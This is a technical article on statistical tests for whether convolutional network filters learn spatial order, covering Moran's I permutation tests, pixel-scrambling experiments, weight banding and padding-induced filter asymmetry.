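Retraining takes time, and a much cheaper test shuffles the weights of a filter instead of the pixels of the images. It needs a measure of spatial order, such as Moran's I, which geographers use to measure how similar neighbouring places are. For a filter with n weights and E pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours,

I = (n/E) · Σ_pairs (w_i − w̄)(w_j − w̄) / Σ_i (w_i − w̄)²,

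where w̄ is the average weight. The upper sum runs over the neighbouring pairs and the lower one over all the weights. A 3×3 filter has n = 9 and E = 12. The score is high when neighbouring weights are similar and negative when they tend to fall on opposite sides of the average. If we shuffle the weights at random, the average score is −1/(n − 1), or −0.125 for nine weights.

For the vertical edge filter with rows (−1, 0, 1), the weights average zero and their squares add up to 6. Every horizontal pair includes a zero and so contributes nothing. The left and right columns each contain two vertical pairs of equal weights, and each pair contributes 1, for a total of 4. The score is (9/12) · (4/6) = 0.5.

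To judge whether 0.5 is high, we compare it with the scores of all arrangements of the same weights. Three weights of −1, three of 0 and three of 1 have 9!/(3! · 3! · 3!) = 1,680 distinct arrangements. A score of 0.5 requires the three positive weights to be connected, the three negative weights to be connected, and no positive weight to be next to a negative one. Only eight arrangements meet these conditions. Four are vertical or horizontal edges, and the other four are diagonal edges, such as rows (−1, −1, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). None scores higher, so p is 8/1,680, or about 0.005. The eight include the original arrangement, so we don't need to add 1 to the count.

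This result shows that the weights have a spatial order that random shuffling would seldom produce, but it doesn't show where that order came from. The filter here gets p = 0.005 even though its weights were chosen for the example, without using any image or network.

Testing many filters also makes some false positives likely. For example, testing each of 64 untrained filters at the 0.05 level gives about 3 on average, even though the filters have no spatial order beyond chance. A figure showing only those filters would make the untrained network look as if it had learned spatial structure.

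*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown, because the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the error with BERT, a language model, using random, untrained weights. For 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the network's activity correlated with whether the review was positive, at an uncorrected p below 0.05.

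The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 64 filters, the threshold becomes 0.05/64, or about 0.0008, and even the perfect edge filter has a larger p-value than that. Trained filters can have smaller p-values because their weights are rarely equal, and nine different weights have 362,880 arrangements. Rotating or reflecting a filter leaves Moran's I unchanged, so up to eight arrangements tie for the best score and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00002.

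The correction also makes it more important to compute p properly. Suppose we test 64 untrained filters with 99 random shuffles each. In any one filter, the chance that no shuffle does as well as the original is 1/100, so we expect 0.64 such filters. If we compute p as b/m, any such filter has a p of exactly zero and remains significant after any correction. Using (b + 1)/(m + 1) instead raises its p to 0.01, which is not significant after the correction.

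Another option is to test the whole layer once. We average I over all the filters and compare the result with the averages we get by rearranging the nine positions in the same way in every filter. Using the same rearrangement preserves any similarity between the filters, so the test doesn't have to assume that they are independent. For a colour filter, the three weights at each position should move together.

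### Choosing a statistic

Moran's I detects edges well, but it can miss other structure that a person would notice immediately. The table compares it with a simple measure of low-frequency share, the fraction of the variation in the weights that a steady slope across the filter explains. Random arrangements average 0.25 on this second measure, because nine weights can vary around their mean in eight independent ways, and a slope accounts for two of them.

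| Filter | Moran's I | p from shuffling its weights | Low-frequency share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge: every row is (−1, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| Horizontal line: a row of 2s between rows of −1s | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Centre-surround: 8 in the middle, −1 around it | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The line filter has 84 distinct arrangements, and 38 of them score at least as high as the original on Moran's I. The centre-surround filter has nine arrangements, and the original scores lowest because its one strong weight has four neighbours of the opposite sign. If training on natural images produced mostly centre-surround filters, a one-sided test based on Moran's I could fail to detect their structure. Anyone who expects such filters should choose a different statistic before seeing the results, or use a two-sided test.

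The low-frequency share can also be high for filters that don't detect edges. Some versions include the average weight in the low frequencies, so a uniform filter gets a perfect score although it detects only brightness. For larger filters, the usual version adds up the energy below some spatial frequency, and that cutoff is another choice to make in advance.

A Gabor fit compares a filter with a wave that fades with distance from its centre, a common description of oriented filters in networks and the visual cortex. The statistic is the share of the variation in the filter's weights that the best-fitting wave explains. This is reasonable for AlexNet's 11×11 filters, which have 121 weights per colour. But a typical Gabor function has about eight adjustable numbers, such as orientation, wavelength, width and position, so it can fit nearly any set of nine weights. On 3×3 filters, noise and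 edges would both get good fits.

The energy profile is a stable statistic for a whole layer, but it can't distinguish edge filters from rotated mixtures of them. Each scrambled dataset has its own patch covariance, and therefore its own principal components. A profile based on those components mainly tests the theory that links variance to weight. To compare how much weight the layers give to coarse and fine patterns, we should use the components of the natural patches for all the networks. We can then reduce each profile to a single number by correlating it with the average profile of extra networks trained on natural images. These extra networks can't include the natural run being tested, because its profile would then be compared partly with itself.

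Averaging scores across a layer also requires choosing how much each filter counts. Moran's I doesn't depend on the overall size of a filter's weights, so in an unweighted average, filters with near-zero weights count as much as strong ones. Weighting each filter's score by the sum of its squared weights reduces the influence of the weak filters.

The choice of statistic decided the outcome in the best-known use of randomisation in interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that map which pixels of an image matter to a network's prediction. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the new maps with the originals. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially.

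After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map for one group of methods. The map also strongly resembled the original on measures that ignored the signs of its values. But when they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Signs matter for filters too. If we replace the weights of the vertical edge filter with their absolute values, its rows become (1, 0, 1) and Moran's I drops from 0.5 to 0.

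Two other methods produced maps that stayed the same however many layers were random. Their maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no training. A person looking at such a map could easily mistake the edges of the photograph for evidence about the network. The same risk exists with filters, because people tend to see edges and spots in small grids. Comparing scores avoids relying on visual judgment.

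*Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the test to newer methods and cautions that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because some structure from the input survives the randomisation. A permutation test for filters has a similar weakness, because scrambled images aren't pure noise. A high score on them might reflect remaining structure rather than a flaw in the statistic.

### What each shuffle preserves

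A fixed permutation changes only the positions of pixels and keeps every statistical relationship between them, so the classes remain learnable. Patches from scrambled photographs still have correlated pixels, because even pixels some distance apart in a photograph are correlated. The permutation removes the tendency of correlation to be strongest between neighbours. Other shuffles remove other properties, so choosing the wrong one can mean testing a different question.

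| Shuffle | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed permutation | Labels, each image's pixel values, and relationships between pixels at their new positions | Which pixels are neighbours, and so edges and textures |
| Separate permutation for each image | Labels and each image's pixel values | All information about position, including what a given pixel reveals about the class |
| Each pixel shuffled across images | The distribution of values at each position | Relationships between pixels, and the link to the labels unless the shuffle stays within classes |
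| Blocks, in a fixed new order | Everything inside a block | The layout of the blocks and the continuity across their borders |
| Local, within a short distance | The rough layout of the image | Fine detail |
| Fixed permutation at test time only | The trained filters | The match between training and test images |
| Labels | The images | The link between images and labels |
| Gaussian surrogates | The average and covariance of the pixels | Higher-order structure, such as sharp edges |

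Using a separate permutation for each image, rather than one fixed permutation, changes the task. The network can then use only the overall mixture of brightnesses and colours in an image, so its filters might differ because it has much less to learn. With a fixed permutation, a network with access to the whole image could learn the task as well as before.

Shuffling each pixel across images is close to a test in Ojala and Garriga's *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (2010). The paper covers classifiers in general, whose inputs, called features, may be anything from pixels to gene activity. One of its tests permutes the labels to check whether a classifier has found a real connection between data and classes. The other permutes each feature's values separately among examples of the same class. Each feature alone is still as informative about the class, but features no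 longer vary together within a class. If the classifier does worse on the shuffled data, it was using relationships between features.

When applied to images, Ojala and Garriga's second test leaves the average image of each class unchanged, so some correlation between pixels can survive the shuffle. If two pixels both average 1 in one class and −1 in another, and the classes are equally common, the covariance between the pixels is still 1 afterward. This effect should be small in photographs, because a patch carries little information about the class. The digits in MNIST have more distinct average shapes, so more correlation would remain.

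Changing the block size lets us vary the damage gradually. Ivan cut 32×32 images into square blocks and rearranged them, leaving the pixels inside each block in place. A 3×3 filter covers 900 overlapping patches in such an image. With 16×16 blocks, 87% of the patches lie entirely inside one block. The share falls to 64% for 8×8 blocks, 28% for 4×4 and zero for 2×2. But even with 2×2 blocks, six of the 12 pairs of neighbouring pixels in every patch were also neighbours in the original image. If filters depend mainly on correlations between immediate neighbours, they should keep some of their structure at this level, even though the image is unrecognisable.

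Local shuffling removes fine detail first. Ivan's version goes through the image and swaps each pixel with a random one within a given distance. A pixel can move several times, so some end up further away than that distance. *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks* (Deza, Liao and colleagues, 2020) combined both ideas in two series of images. One series starts by rearranging large pieces and moves on to smaller ones. The other starts with the smallest pieces, which preserves the coarse layout for as long as possible. Both end with complete scrambling. Comparing the early stages of the two series tells us the most about the origin of small filters, because the first series leaves most patches intact at that point while the second disrupts nearly all of them.

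Deza and colleagues also trained networks on intact images and scrambled only the test images. This measures how much a trained network relies on the natural arrangement of pixels, but not how its filters formed, because the filters no longer change during testing. People sometimes confuse a drop in accuracy from this test with the effect of training on scrambled images, where the network can adapt to the scrambling.

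Gaussian surrogates, such as the blurred controls in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment, test whether covariance is enough to explain the filters. A fixed permutation can't show this, because it removes local correlations and sharp edges together. Rotating all the images tests whether a preference for some orientations comes from the images or from the network's design.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about randomised networks. It recommends comparing a finding with several alternatives, such as a network with entirely random weights, one with a single block of layers reset, and one that is only partly trained. It also describes the mistake of measuring something other than what the claim is about. Reporting a low p-value from shuffling a filter's weights as proof that the filter learned from edges in photographs would be this kind of mistake.

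Any combination of shuffle and statistic is worth trying on data where the answer is known before relying on it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of Adebayo and colleagues' test depends on the images and the task. It built images containing two objects, trained networks to identify one of them, and checked whether the maps highlighted the right object. On these tasks, a method that had failed the original test passed.

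To check the test, we could generate images made only of vertical stripes in random positions and labelled by their width. Networks trained on them should have first layers with vertical structure, and the test should detect it. If it doesn't, the statistic is measuring the wrong thing or there are too few runs. We could then generate images in which every pixel is an independent random number. Scrambling makes no statistical difference to such images, so if we repeat the whole test many times with new images and seeds, p should be 0.05 or less in about 5% of the repetitions. If this happens much more often, the procedure has a mistake.

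## What networks learn from scrambled images

A convolutional network can still learn to classify images after a fixed pixel permutation, and on easy images it loses very little accuracy. Ivan trained a network modelled on VGG16 on intact and scrambled versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). The table gives the best test accuracies for this network and the fully connected control.

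| Images | Convolutional, intact | Convolutional, scrambled | Fully connected, intact | Fully connected, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The convolutional network loses 1.3 percentage points on MNIST and 31.6 on CIFAR-10. Digits in MNIST are centred and similar in size, so the brightness of particular pixels is very useful for identifying the digit, and equally useful after those pixels have moved. Objects in CIFAR-10 appear in different places. On intact photographs, a filter that responds to part of a wheel works wherever the wheel is. After scrambling, a wheel on the left and the same wheel on the right become two unrelated patterns of pixels, and the network has to learn each separately.

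Scrambling left hardly any pixels next to their original neighbours, so the patches contained almost no strokes for a filter to match. An accuracy of 98.2% on scrambled MNIST therefore doesn't mean that the filters have learned edges or pen strokes. Someone who knew only the accuracies might wrongly guess that scrambling had barely changed what the network learned.

In Ivan's experiments, the convolutional network always did slightly worse than the fully connected one on scrambled images, but this isn't a general rule. In *Kaleidoscope*, Dao, Sohoni and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet18 on scrambled CIFAR-10 and got 73.7% accuracy, against 61.2% for a fully connected network. Their networks and training procedures differed from Ivan's, so it's hard to say why the results differ.

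Test error rises much more when each image gets its own permutation than when all images share one. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet18, on MNIST. Its test error was about 1.4–2.5% on intact images, 4–6% with one shared permutation, and 44–46% with a different permutation for each image.

Ivan also compared the mistakes his convolutional network made on CIFAR-10 before and after scrambling. Both times, it recognised ships and automobiles best and most often confused cats with dogs. For each class, he correlated the two networks' predictions and got an average of 0.87, ranging from 0.65 for deer to 0.98 for dogs. These correlations include the correct predictions, which usually outnumber any single kind of error, so they would be high even if the errors had little in common. The shared confusion of cats and dogs is more informative, but it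 could just mean that photographs of them have similar colours in similar places.

Accuracy also dropped considerably when Ivan cut the images into 16 blocks of 8×8 pixels and rearranged them, even though most patches stayed intact. The first-layer filters could have stayed much the same, but the rearrangement destroyed the layout that later layers rely on when they combine information over larger areas.

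Accuracy also fell quickly as local shuffling moved pixels further, until it reached the level of full scrambling. Here Ivan trained separate networks on single colour channels. They did only about 2% worse than a three-channel network on intact images, but shuffling reduced their accuracy considerably more. Each pixel kept its colour, so the three-channel network could still use the relationships between the channels.

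Ivan's last experiment used dilated filters, whose weights are spaced out. He replaced the stack of convolutional layers with two layers of 64 filters, each with 4×4 weights four pixels apart, so each filter spanned 13×13 pixels of its input. Accuracy on scrambled CIFAR-10 rose to 62%. He suggests that scrambling turns local correlations into long-range ones, which a dilated filter is more likely to capture.

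That explanation doesn't work for a uniformly random permutation, which is equally likely to send two former neighbours to any two positions. On average, 16 widely spaced positions therefore contain no more former neighbours than 16 adjacent ones. The gain more likely came from another change, such as more weights per filter or far fewer layers.

### The original arrangement is still in the data

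Scrambling hides the arrangement of the pixels from a small filter, but anyone with enough images can recover it. In *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, Rahman and Nemenman (2023) generated 40,000 images of 50×50 pixels by layering opaque discs. They applied the same permutation to every image and computed the correlation between every pair of pixels. They then used t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar items close together on a map, and treated strongly correlated pixels as similar.

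The distances between pixels on this map matched the original distances almost perfectly, and the correlation was already above 0.9 with only 157 images. Rahman and Nemenman made the map entirely from the artificial images, but it also unscrambled photographs of landscapes, faces and animals. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) recovers the layout of scrambled MNIST images by looking for symmetries in the data. It reports r = 0.995 for 15×15 crops and 0.947 for 27×27 crops.

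Dao and colleagues used the same regularity to help their ResNet18. They put a layer in front of it that can represent any permutation, and trained this layer to make the rearranged images vary smoothly from pixel to pixel. The ResNet18 then reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% with an ordinary dense layer in front and 94.9% on intact images. The smoothness of natural images was therefore enough to restore nearly all of the accuracy lost to scrambling.

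A network can also learn something about the original layout without such help. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes a network trained to remove noise from 100,000 scrambled photographs of faces. It did significantly worse than a network trained on intact faces, even though scrambling makes the task no harder in principle, because an ideal denoiser could unscramble the image, clean it and scramble it again. But when the researchers moved the pixels in the patterns it used to represent an image back to their original positions, the patterns followed the shape of the face, though they were noisier and less precise than those of the network trained on intact faces.

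### Filters learned for three tasks

Deza and colleagues trained networks on intact and fully scrambled images, using tasks that depend on local structure to different degrees, and displayed the learned filters. They used VGG11, which has 3×3 filters, and a network with three convolutional layers, 5×5 filters and about 6,000 weights. They trained each network five times per condition, and each run started from the same random weights in every condition.

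| Task | Small network, intact | Small network, scrambled | VGG11, intact | VGG11, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Diagonal edges, some with colour contrast | No clear pattern | Small edges at four orientations | Mostly centre-surround |
| Recognising textures | Horizontal and vertical patterns | No clear pattern | Horizontal and vertical patterns | Centre-surround, some horizontal or vertical |
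| Estimating average colour | Random-looking | Random-looking | Random-looking | Random-looking |

For object recognition, accuracy changed along with the filters. VGG11 clearly beat the fully connected networks on intact CIFAR-10 images, but its lead shrank as the scrambling increased. On fully scrambled images, it was about as accurate as fully connected networks with the same number of weights.

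Deza and colleagues repeated this experiment with CIFAR-10 images redrawn in the textures of paintings, which makes texture a less reliable clue to the object. The small network again learned diagonal edges from the intact images. VGG11 again learned edge filters from intact images and centre-surround filters from scrambled ones, and both were even more noticeable than before.

For the texture task, they turned each CIFAR-10 photograph into a texture. They did this by colouring random noise to match the photograph and applying style transfer, which gives one image the texture of another. The networks had to identify the class of the original photograph. Scrambling the pixels changed the filters here too, but accuracy hardly fell, and both convolutional networks remained more accurate than the fully connected ones.

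Deza and colleagues suggest that the later layers of the small network may compensate for the change by combining information in more complex ways. A simpler possibility is that the network learned to recognise typical mixtures of colours. The textures took their colours from the photographs, and scrambling doesn't change how much of each colour an image contains. Sharing weights across positions would help the network recognise these mixtures however the pixels are arranged. If the network relies on colour in this way, the edge-like filters learned on intact textures would be real but not very important for accuracy. Replacing them after training would test this.

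In the colour task, the networks had to output an image's average red, green and blue values. Their errors fell during training, but the filters looked random in both conditions. Since the networks in both conditions started with the same weights and ended with similar filters, Deza and colleagues conclude that the learning took place in later layers.

This is plausible, because a random filter already passes on information about colour. But the training settings also differed. The initial step size was 0.01 for recognising objects and 0.0001 for estimating colour, and training lasted 40 passes through the data instead of 100. The tasks used different measures of error, so the step sizes aren't directly comparable, but steps as small as 0.0001 might leave the first layer almost unchanged whatever the task. The colour result is therefore weak evidence that the task determines whether edge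 filters appear.

The comparison between intact and scrambled images is stronger because the settings stayed the same, but it still relies on people looking at pictures of filters. Deza and colleagues write that "proper quantification to justify these claims is still needed". They also used the same full-scrambling map in all five runs, so the runs show how much the starting weights matter but not the choice of permutation. With only one permutation, a ranking test could not give a p-value below ½.

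VGG11's training error was also harder to reduce on scrambled objects, so some of the differences could reflect slower learning. Random crops and flips are a less likely explanation. The paper doesn't state whether they were applied before or after the scrambling, but if they had been applied after, the fully connected networks should have become less accurate too, and they didn't.

### Centre-surround filters without spatial order

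VGG11's centre-surround filters are surprising because a spot on a contrasting background looks like a spatial pattern, and scrambling should have removed spatial patterns. Deza and colleagues note that the filters resemble those in earlier networks, where a narrow layer forces them to form, but they didn't vary VGG11's width. Whitening could also explain the filters. This explanation is an inference from the algebra, not a finding of Deza and colleagues, and nobody seems to have tested it on these networks.

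A 32×32 image has 900 patches of size 3×3. After scrambling, any two positions in a patch, whether adjacent or at opposite corners, hold a different random pair of pixels in each patch. Averaged over all the patches, every pair of positions therefore has nearly the same covariance. This shared covariance is well above zero because even distant pixels in photographs are correlated.

Suppose each of the nine pixels has variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The patch covariance is then

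Σ = (1 − ρ)I + ρJ,

where I is the identity matrix and J is a 9×9 matrix of ones. The uniform pattern has variance 1 + 8ρ, and the eight other components all have variance 1 − ρ. For ρ = 0.5, these are 5 and 0.5. Dividing each component by its standard deviation, and then returning to the original pixels, gives the whitening matrix

Σ^(−1/2) = (I − J/9)/√0.5 + (J/9)/√5.

Each row of this matrix is a filter with one weight of 1.31 and eight of −0.11. Stronger correlation makes the contrast larger:

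| Correlation between all pairs | One weight | The other eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | −0.11 |
| 0.9 | 2.85 | −0.31 |

Pixels can be correlated without having any spatial order. Ghosh, Gupta and Motani (2019), in *Investigating Convolutional Neural Networks using Spatial Orderness*, describe images in which each pixel is the sum of a brightness level shared by the whole image and its own noise. If the shared level and the noise each have variance 0.5, every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.5, and rearranging the pixels does not change the images' statistics.

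In such an image, the eight small negative weights subtract an estimate of the shared brightness rather than detect dark surroundings. Haufe and colleagues' formula gives the filter a pattern of 0.88 at the strongly weighted pixel and 0.17 at each of the others.

This doesn't explain why the strong weight would be in the middle. The whitening matrix has nine rows, with the strong weight at a different position in each, and only one of them looks like a centre-surround filter. Other sets of filters whiten the patches equally well, including sets with no isolated strong weight. If the strong weight's position were random, only about seven of VGG11's 64 filters would have it in the middle. A person looking through the filters might notice those seven and overlook similar filters with the strong weight in a corner, or the network's design might favour the middle. Counting how many filters have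 the strong weight at each position would help tell these explanations apart.

Measuring the surrounding weights would also help test whether whitening is responsible. If it is, the corner weights should be about as negative as the side weights on scrambled images, because all pairs of pixels are equally correlated. On intact photographs, the side weights should be more negative than the corner weights, because the sides are closer to the centre.

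### Measuring the order in filters

Ghosh and colleagues did measure what happens to filters when the arrangement of an image changes. Their statistic, spatial orderness, compares positions one step apart with positions two steps apart. If q is a neighbour of p, and r is two steps from p, then

orderness = E[(x(p) − x(r))²] / E[(x(p) − x(q))²] − 1,

where x is the value at a position and E is an average over many such triples. If values drift gradually across the image in independent random steps, the difference over two steps has twice the variance of the difference over one, so the score is 1. If distance makes no difference, it is 0. The same formula applies to the weights of a filter.

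The researchers trained a network with three convolutional layers on six random samples of MNIST, each with 1,000 training images. They divided the images into blocks of 3×3 pixels and swapped random pairs of blocks 0, 25, 50 or 100 times. The orderness of the trained filters fell sharply as the number of swaps increased. This is better evidence than a visual comparison because the researchers measured the change and repeated the experiment on several samples.

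However, these images were digits with rearranged blocks, not fully scrambled photographs. The paper also doesn't specify whether every image received the same swaps. If the swaps differed between images, they also made the digits harder to recognise, which could partly explain the change in the filters.

In another experiment, Ghosh and colleagues left the images intact and widened the first-layer filters from 3 to 27 pixels. Orderness fell by almost half. Scores from networks with different filter sizes therefore aren't directly comparable, even if the networks learned from the same images.

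They also argue mathematically that ordered inputs are likely to produce ordered filters. Each filter is built up from patches of its input, so their proof can set upper limits on how much its weights differ over one step and over two. But orderness depends on the ratio of these differences, which the upper limits don't determine, so the experiments support the claim better than the proof does.

Like Moran's I, orderness gives centre-surround filters a low score. On VGG11, it would probably detect the loss of edge filters under scrambling but miss the centre-surround filters that replaced them.

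No published study seems to have compared filters from intact and fully scrambled photographs using a numerical measure and many different permutations. Recent work uses scrambling for other purposes. Zhang and Louis use it to check whether measures meant to predict a network's test error respond to changes in the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) uses it to test how sparse autoencoders depend on the smoothness of images. Scrambling spreads an image's energy more evenly over coarse and fine patterns, so an autoencoder restricted to coarse patterns reconstructs scrambled images less well, no matter how many features it may use at once.

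### An effect in later layers

Scrambled training images can also change what deeper layers represent. People tend to see three separate corners as a triangle if the corners line up, an effect that psychologists call closure. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network trained on photographs shows something similar. They used a later version of Inception, trained on ImageNet, and gave it complete triangles, aligned corners and corners turned in the wrong directions. For each set of three images, they computed

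C = s(aligned, complete) − s(disordered, complete),

where s is the cosine similarity between the network's responses in its second-to-last layer. A positive C means that the aligned corners resemble the triangle more than the disordered ones do. To prevent the network from matching pixels directly, they rotated the complete triangle relative to the corners.

C was positive for the network trained on intact photographs and increased as the visible edges grew longer. Networks trained on photographs with shuffled pixels or on white noise showed no such effect. The researchers found the same pattern in a much smaller network with three convolutional layers, trained eight to ten times from different starting weights. For Inception, the significance tests treated sets of triangles as the independent observations, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between trained networks.

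Kim and colleagues state that a large network can memorise shuffled images but won't generalise to new ones. This doesn't fit the results on CIFAR-10, where training on scrambled images gave 57.3% accuracy in Ivan's network and 73.7% in Dao and colleagues' ResNet18, compared with 10% for guessing. Memorisation alone probably doesn't explain the missing closure effect either, because Inception trained on random labels can only memorise and still showed a weak closure effect.

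The test images are a more serious concern. Kim and colleagues don't mention shuffling the triangles. If the triangles were intact, the network trained on shuffled photographs was tested on a pixel arrangement absent from its training. Its C might then be zero because the triangles were unfamiliar, rather than because it had learned nothing about how distant parts of an image fit together. Applying the training permutation to the triangles would help distinguish these explanations.

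An untrained Inception also had a small positive C. In networks trained on shuffled pixels, C fell to near zero almost immediately after training began and stayed there. Training on shuffled images therefore removed a tendency that was present before training, which we couldn't have seen by comparing only the two trained networks.

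## Filter structure that comes from the architecture

Scrambling the training images tests whether filters depend on which pixels are neighbours. But filters also depend on how the network pools, pads and steps across its input, and changing any of these can change the patterns, even with the same training photographs. One example is the stripes in the last convolutional layer of some image classifiers.

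### Horizontal bands in the last layer

Petrov, Voss, Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, displayed each filter by compressing its many input channels into three colours with non-negative matrix factorisation. The final convolutional layers of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not AlexNet, showed horizontal stripes, because the weights changed from the top of a filter to the bottom but hardly at all from left to right. The stripes were so uniform that the team first suspected a bug.

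The proposed explanation is global average pooling. Many classifiers average each channel over all positions before the fully connected layer, which removes information about whether a feature was at the top or bottom of the image. AlexNet has no such step, and its fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position. These weights vary strongly with height in the image. Petrov and colleagues suggest that banded filters preserve some of the vertical information that pooling would otherwise remove.

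For example, suppose one channel is 1 where there is sky and 0 elsewhere, and another is 1 where there is grass and 0 elsewhere. A filter two rows high adds the sky channel in its top row to the grass channel in its bottom row, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It gives 1 where sky lies directly above grass, and 0 within the sky, within the grass, or where grass lies above sky. Its average over the image is therefore positive for a landscape and zero for the same landscape upside down. A filter with identical top and bottom rows would give the same average for both images.

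To find the cause of the bands, the team built a simplified network with six groups of convolutions, global average pooling and one fully connected layer. It reliably developed bands in its last convolutional layer, and usually in the two before it. They then changed one thing at a time, retraining the network after each change.

| Change | Result in the simplified network |
|---|---|
| Rotate the images by 90° | The bands become vertical |
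| Remove global average pooling | No bands |
| Average along each row only, which preserves height | No bands in the last layer, clear bands in the layer before it |

Removing the pooling also gave the fully connected layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted, so the comparison did not fully isolate the effect of pooling. Averaging along rows increased the weights only sevenfold. The bands disappeared from the last layer, as the explanation predicts, because the fully connected layer now received information about vertical position directly. The team was surprised to find bands one layer earlier, although the unmodified network usually had them there too.

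They repeated the first two changes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Rotation affected the bands in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but made little difference in VGG19. Bands also form in the standard VGG19, even though its last pooling step leaves a 7×7 grid, which already lets the fully connected layers treat top and bottom differently. Global average pooling probably causes bands in some designs, but it can't be the only cause.

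### What rotating the images tests

If a network has square filters and pooling regions, and the same padding on all four sides, the argument about fully connected networks and scrambled images also applies to rotating the images by 90°. If we rotate the starting weights along with the images, training produces a rotated copy of the original network. The rotated starting weights are just as likely as the originals, so in practice we only need to rotate the images.

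In such a network, any directional pattern should rotate when the images are rotated. If it doesn't, something in the design or the training code treats the directions differently. The vertical bands are good evidence that the stripes get their direction from the photographs, where top and bottom differ much more than left and right.

A fixed pixel permutation can't isolate the effect of direction, because it also changes which pixels are neighbours. Rotation keeps neighbours together and only turns each patch. The patches' principal components turn too, but their variances don't change. If filters change after a rotation, the reason can't be a loss of edges or local correlation.

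Both the images and the architecture contributed to the bands. The bands turned with the photographs, but they disappeared from most of the networks when the team removed the pooling. So even if a pattern turns with the images, the images may not be enough to produce it.

As with a permutation, any random left-right flips should come before the rotation, because flips applied after it would swap the top and bottom of the original scene. Rotation is also little help in finding out where centre-surround filters come from, because they look the same after a quarter turn.

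### How padding makes filters lopsided

A 3×3 filter can't be centred on a pixel at the edge of an image unless there are values beyond the edge, so most networks add a border of zeros, called padding. Padding can cause trouble when the filter has a stride of 2, meaning it moves two pixels at a time. Networks often use this stride to shrink their feature maps.

When a row of four values, a, b, c and d, has a zero added at each end, a filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2 covers (0, a, b) and then (b, c, d). Another step would take it past the end, so it never covers the zero on the right. With five values, it covers (0, a, b), (b, c, d) and (d, e, 0), which include both zeros.

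*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that this happens throughout standard ResNets. The five downsampling layers in these networks receive maps that are 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14 pixels wide. Because these widths are all even, the filters cover more padding at the top and left than at the bottom and right.

At the last of these layers, a 3×3 filter has 7×7 positions. Its top left weight falls on padding at 13 of these 49 positions, and its bottom right weight at none. Positions where a weight multiplies a padding zero add nothing to that weight's update. Opposite corners of the filter are therefore trained on different data, and the layer's average filter can become lopsided.

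To avoid this, the input width n and output width m of each such layer must satisfy n = 2m − 1. With five such layers, the image width must be one more than a multiple of 32. A width of 225 works, because the maps then shrink to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8. Alsallakh and colleagues enlarged the images to 225×225 by adding a constant line of pixels on randomly chosen sides, which adds no information about the scene. After retraining, the average filters were much more symmetric, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in all five networks tested.

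With 224×224 images, filling the padding with values from the opposite side of the map instead of zeros also made the average filters highly symmetric. VGG networks shrink their maps with 2×2 pooling and no padding, and their average filters stayed mostly symmetric even at 225×225, a size that 2×2 pooling doesn't divide evenly. The photographs were essentially the same throughout, so these results are strong evidence that uneven zero padding caused the skew.

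The team had started with a traffic light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next, although the light was clearly visible. The detector's score for a light was 7% in one band of the image, but high when the team shifted the scene up or down. When they gave the network an all-zero image, they found lines near the borders of its feature maps. This check is easy to run on any network. A uniform image contains no features, so any variation within a map must come from the way the network handles borders. *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* (2021) presents further visual checks for such artefacts.

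Small networks can have the same problem. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 images are 32, so a 3×3 filter with a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding on each side would read the padding unevenly. With a stride of 1, it would read the padding on all four sides.

### Symmetry in the average filter

Without uneven padding, average filters tend to be symmetric. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, averaged all the grids in a layer, over both filters and input channels, to get one small grid K. They scaled K to length 1 and compared it with its seven rotations and reflections:

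S(K) = 1 − (1/14) Σ_T ‖T(K) − K‖,

where T(K) is the rotated or reflected grid and ‖·‖ is the length. A centre-surround filter scores 1. A vertical edge filter whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1) scores 0.31, which is lower than the average of about 0.4 for random 3×3 grids.

The average of a layer's filters can be symmetric even when most of the filters aren't. Suppose a layer contains one centre-surround filter and four edge filters, one for each direction in which brightness can rise. The edge filters cancel out, so the average has the form of the centre-surround filter and scores 1.

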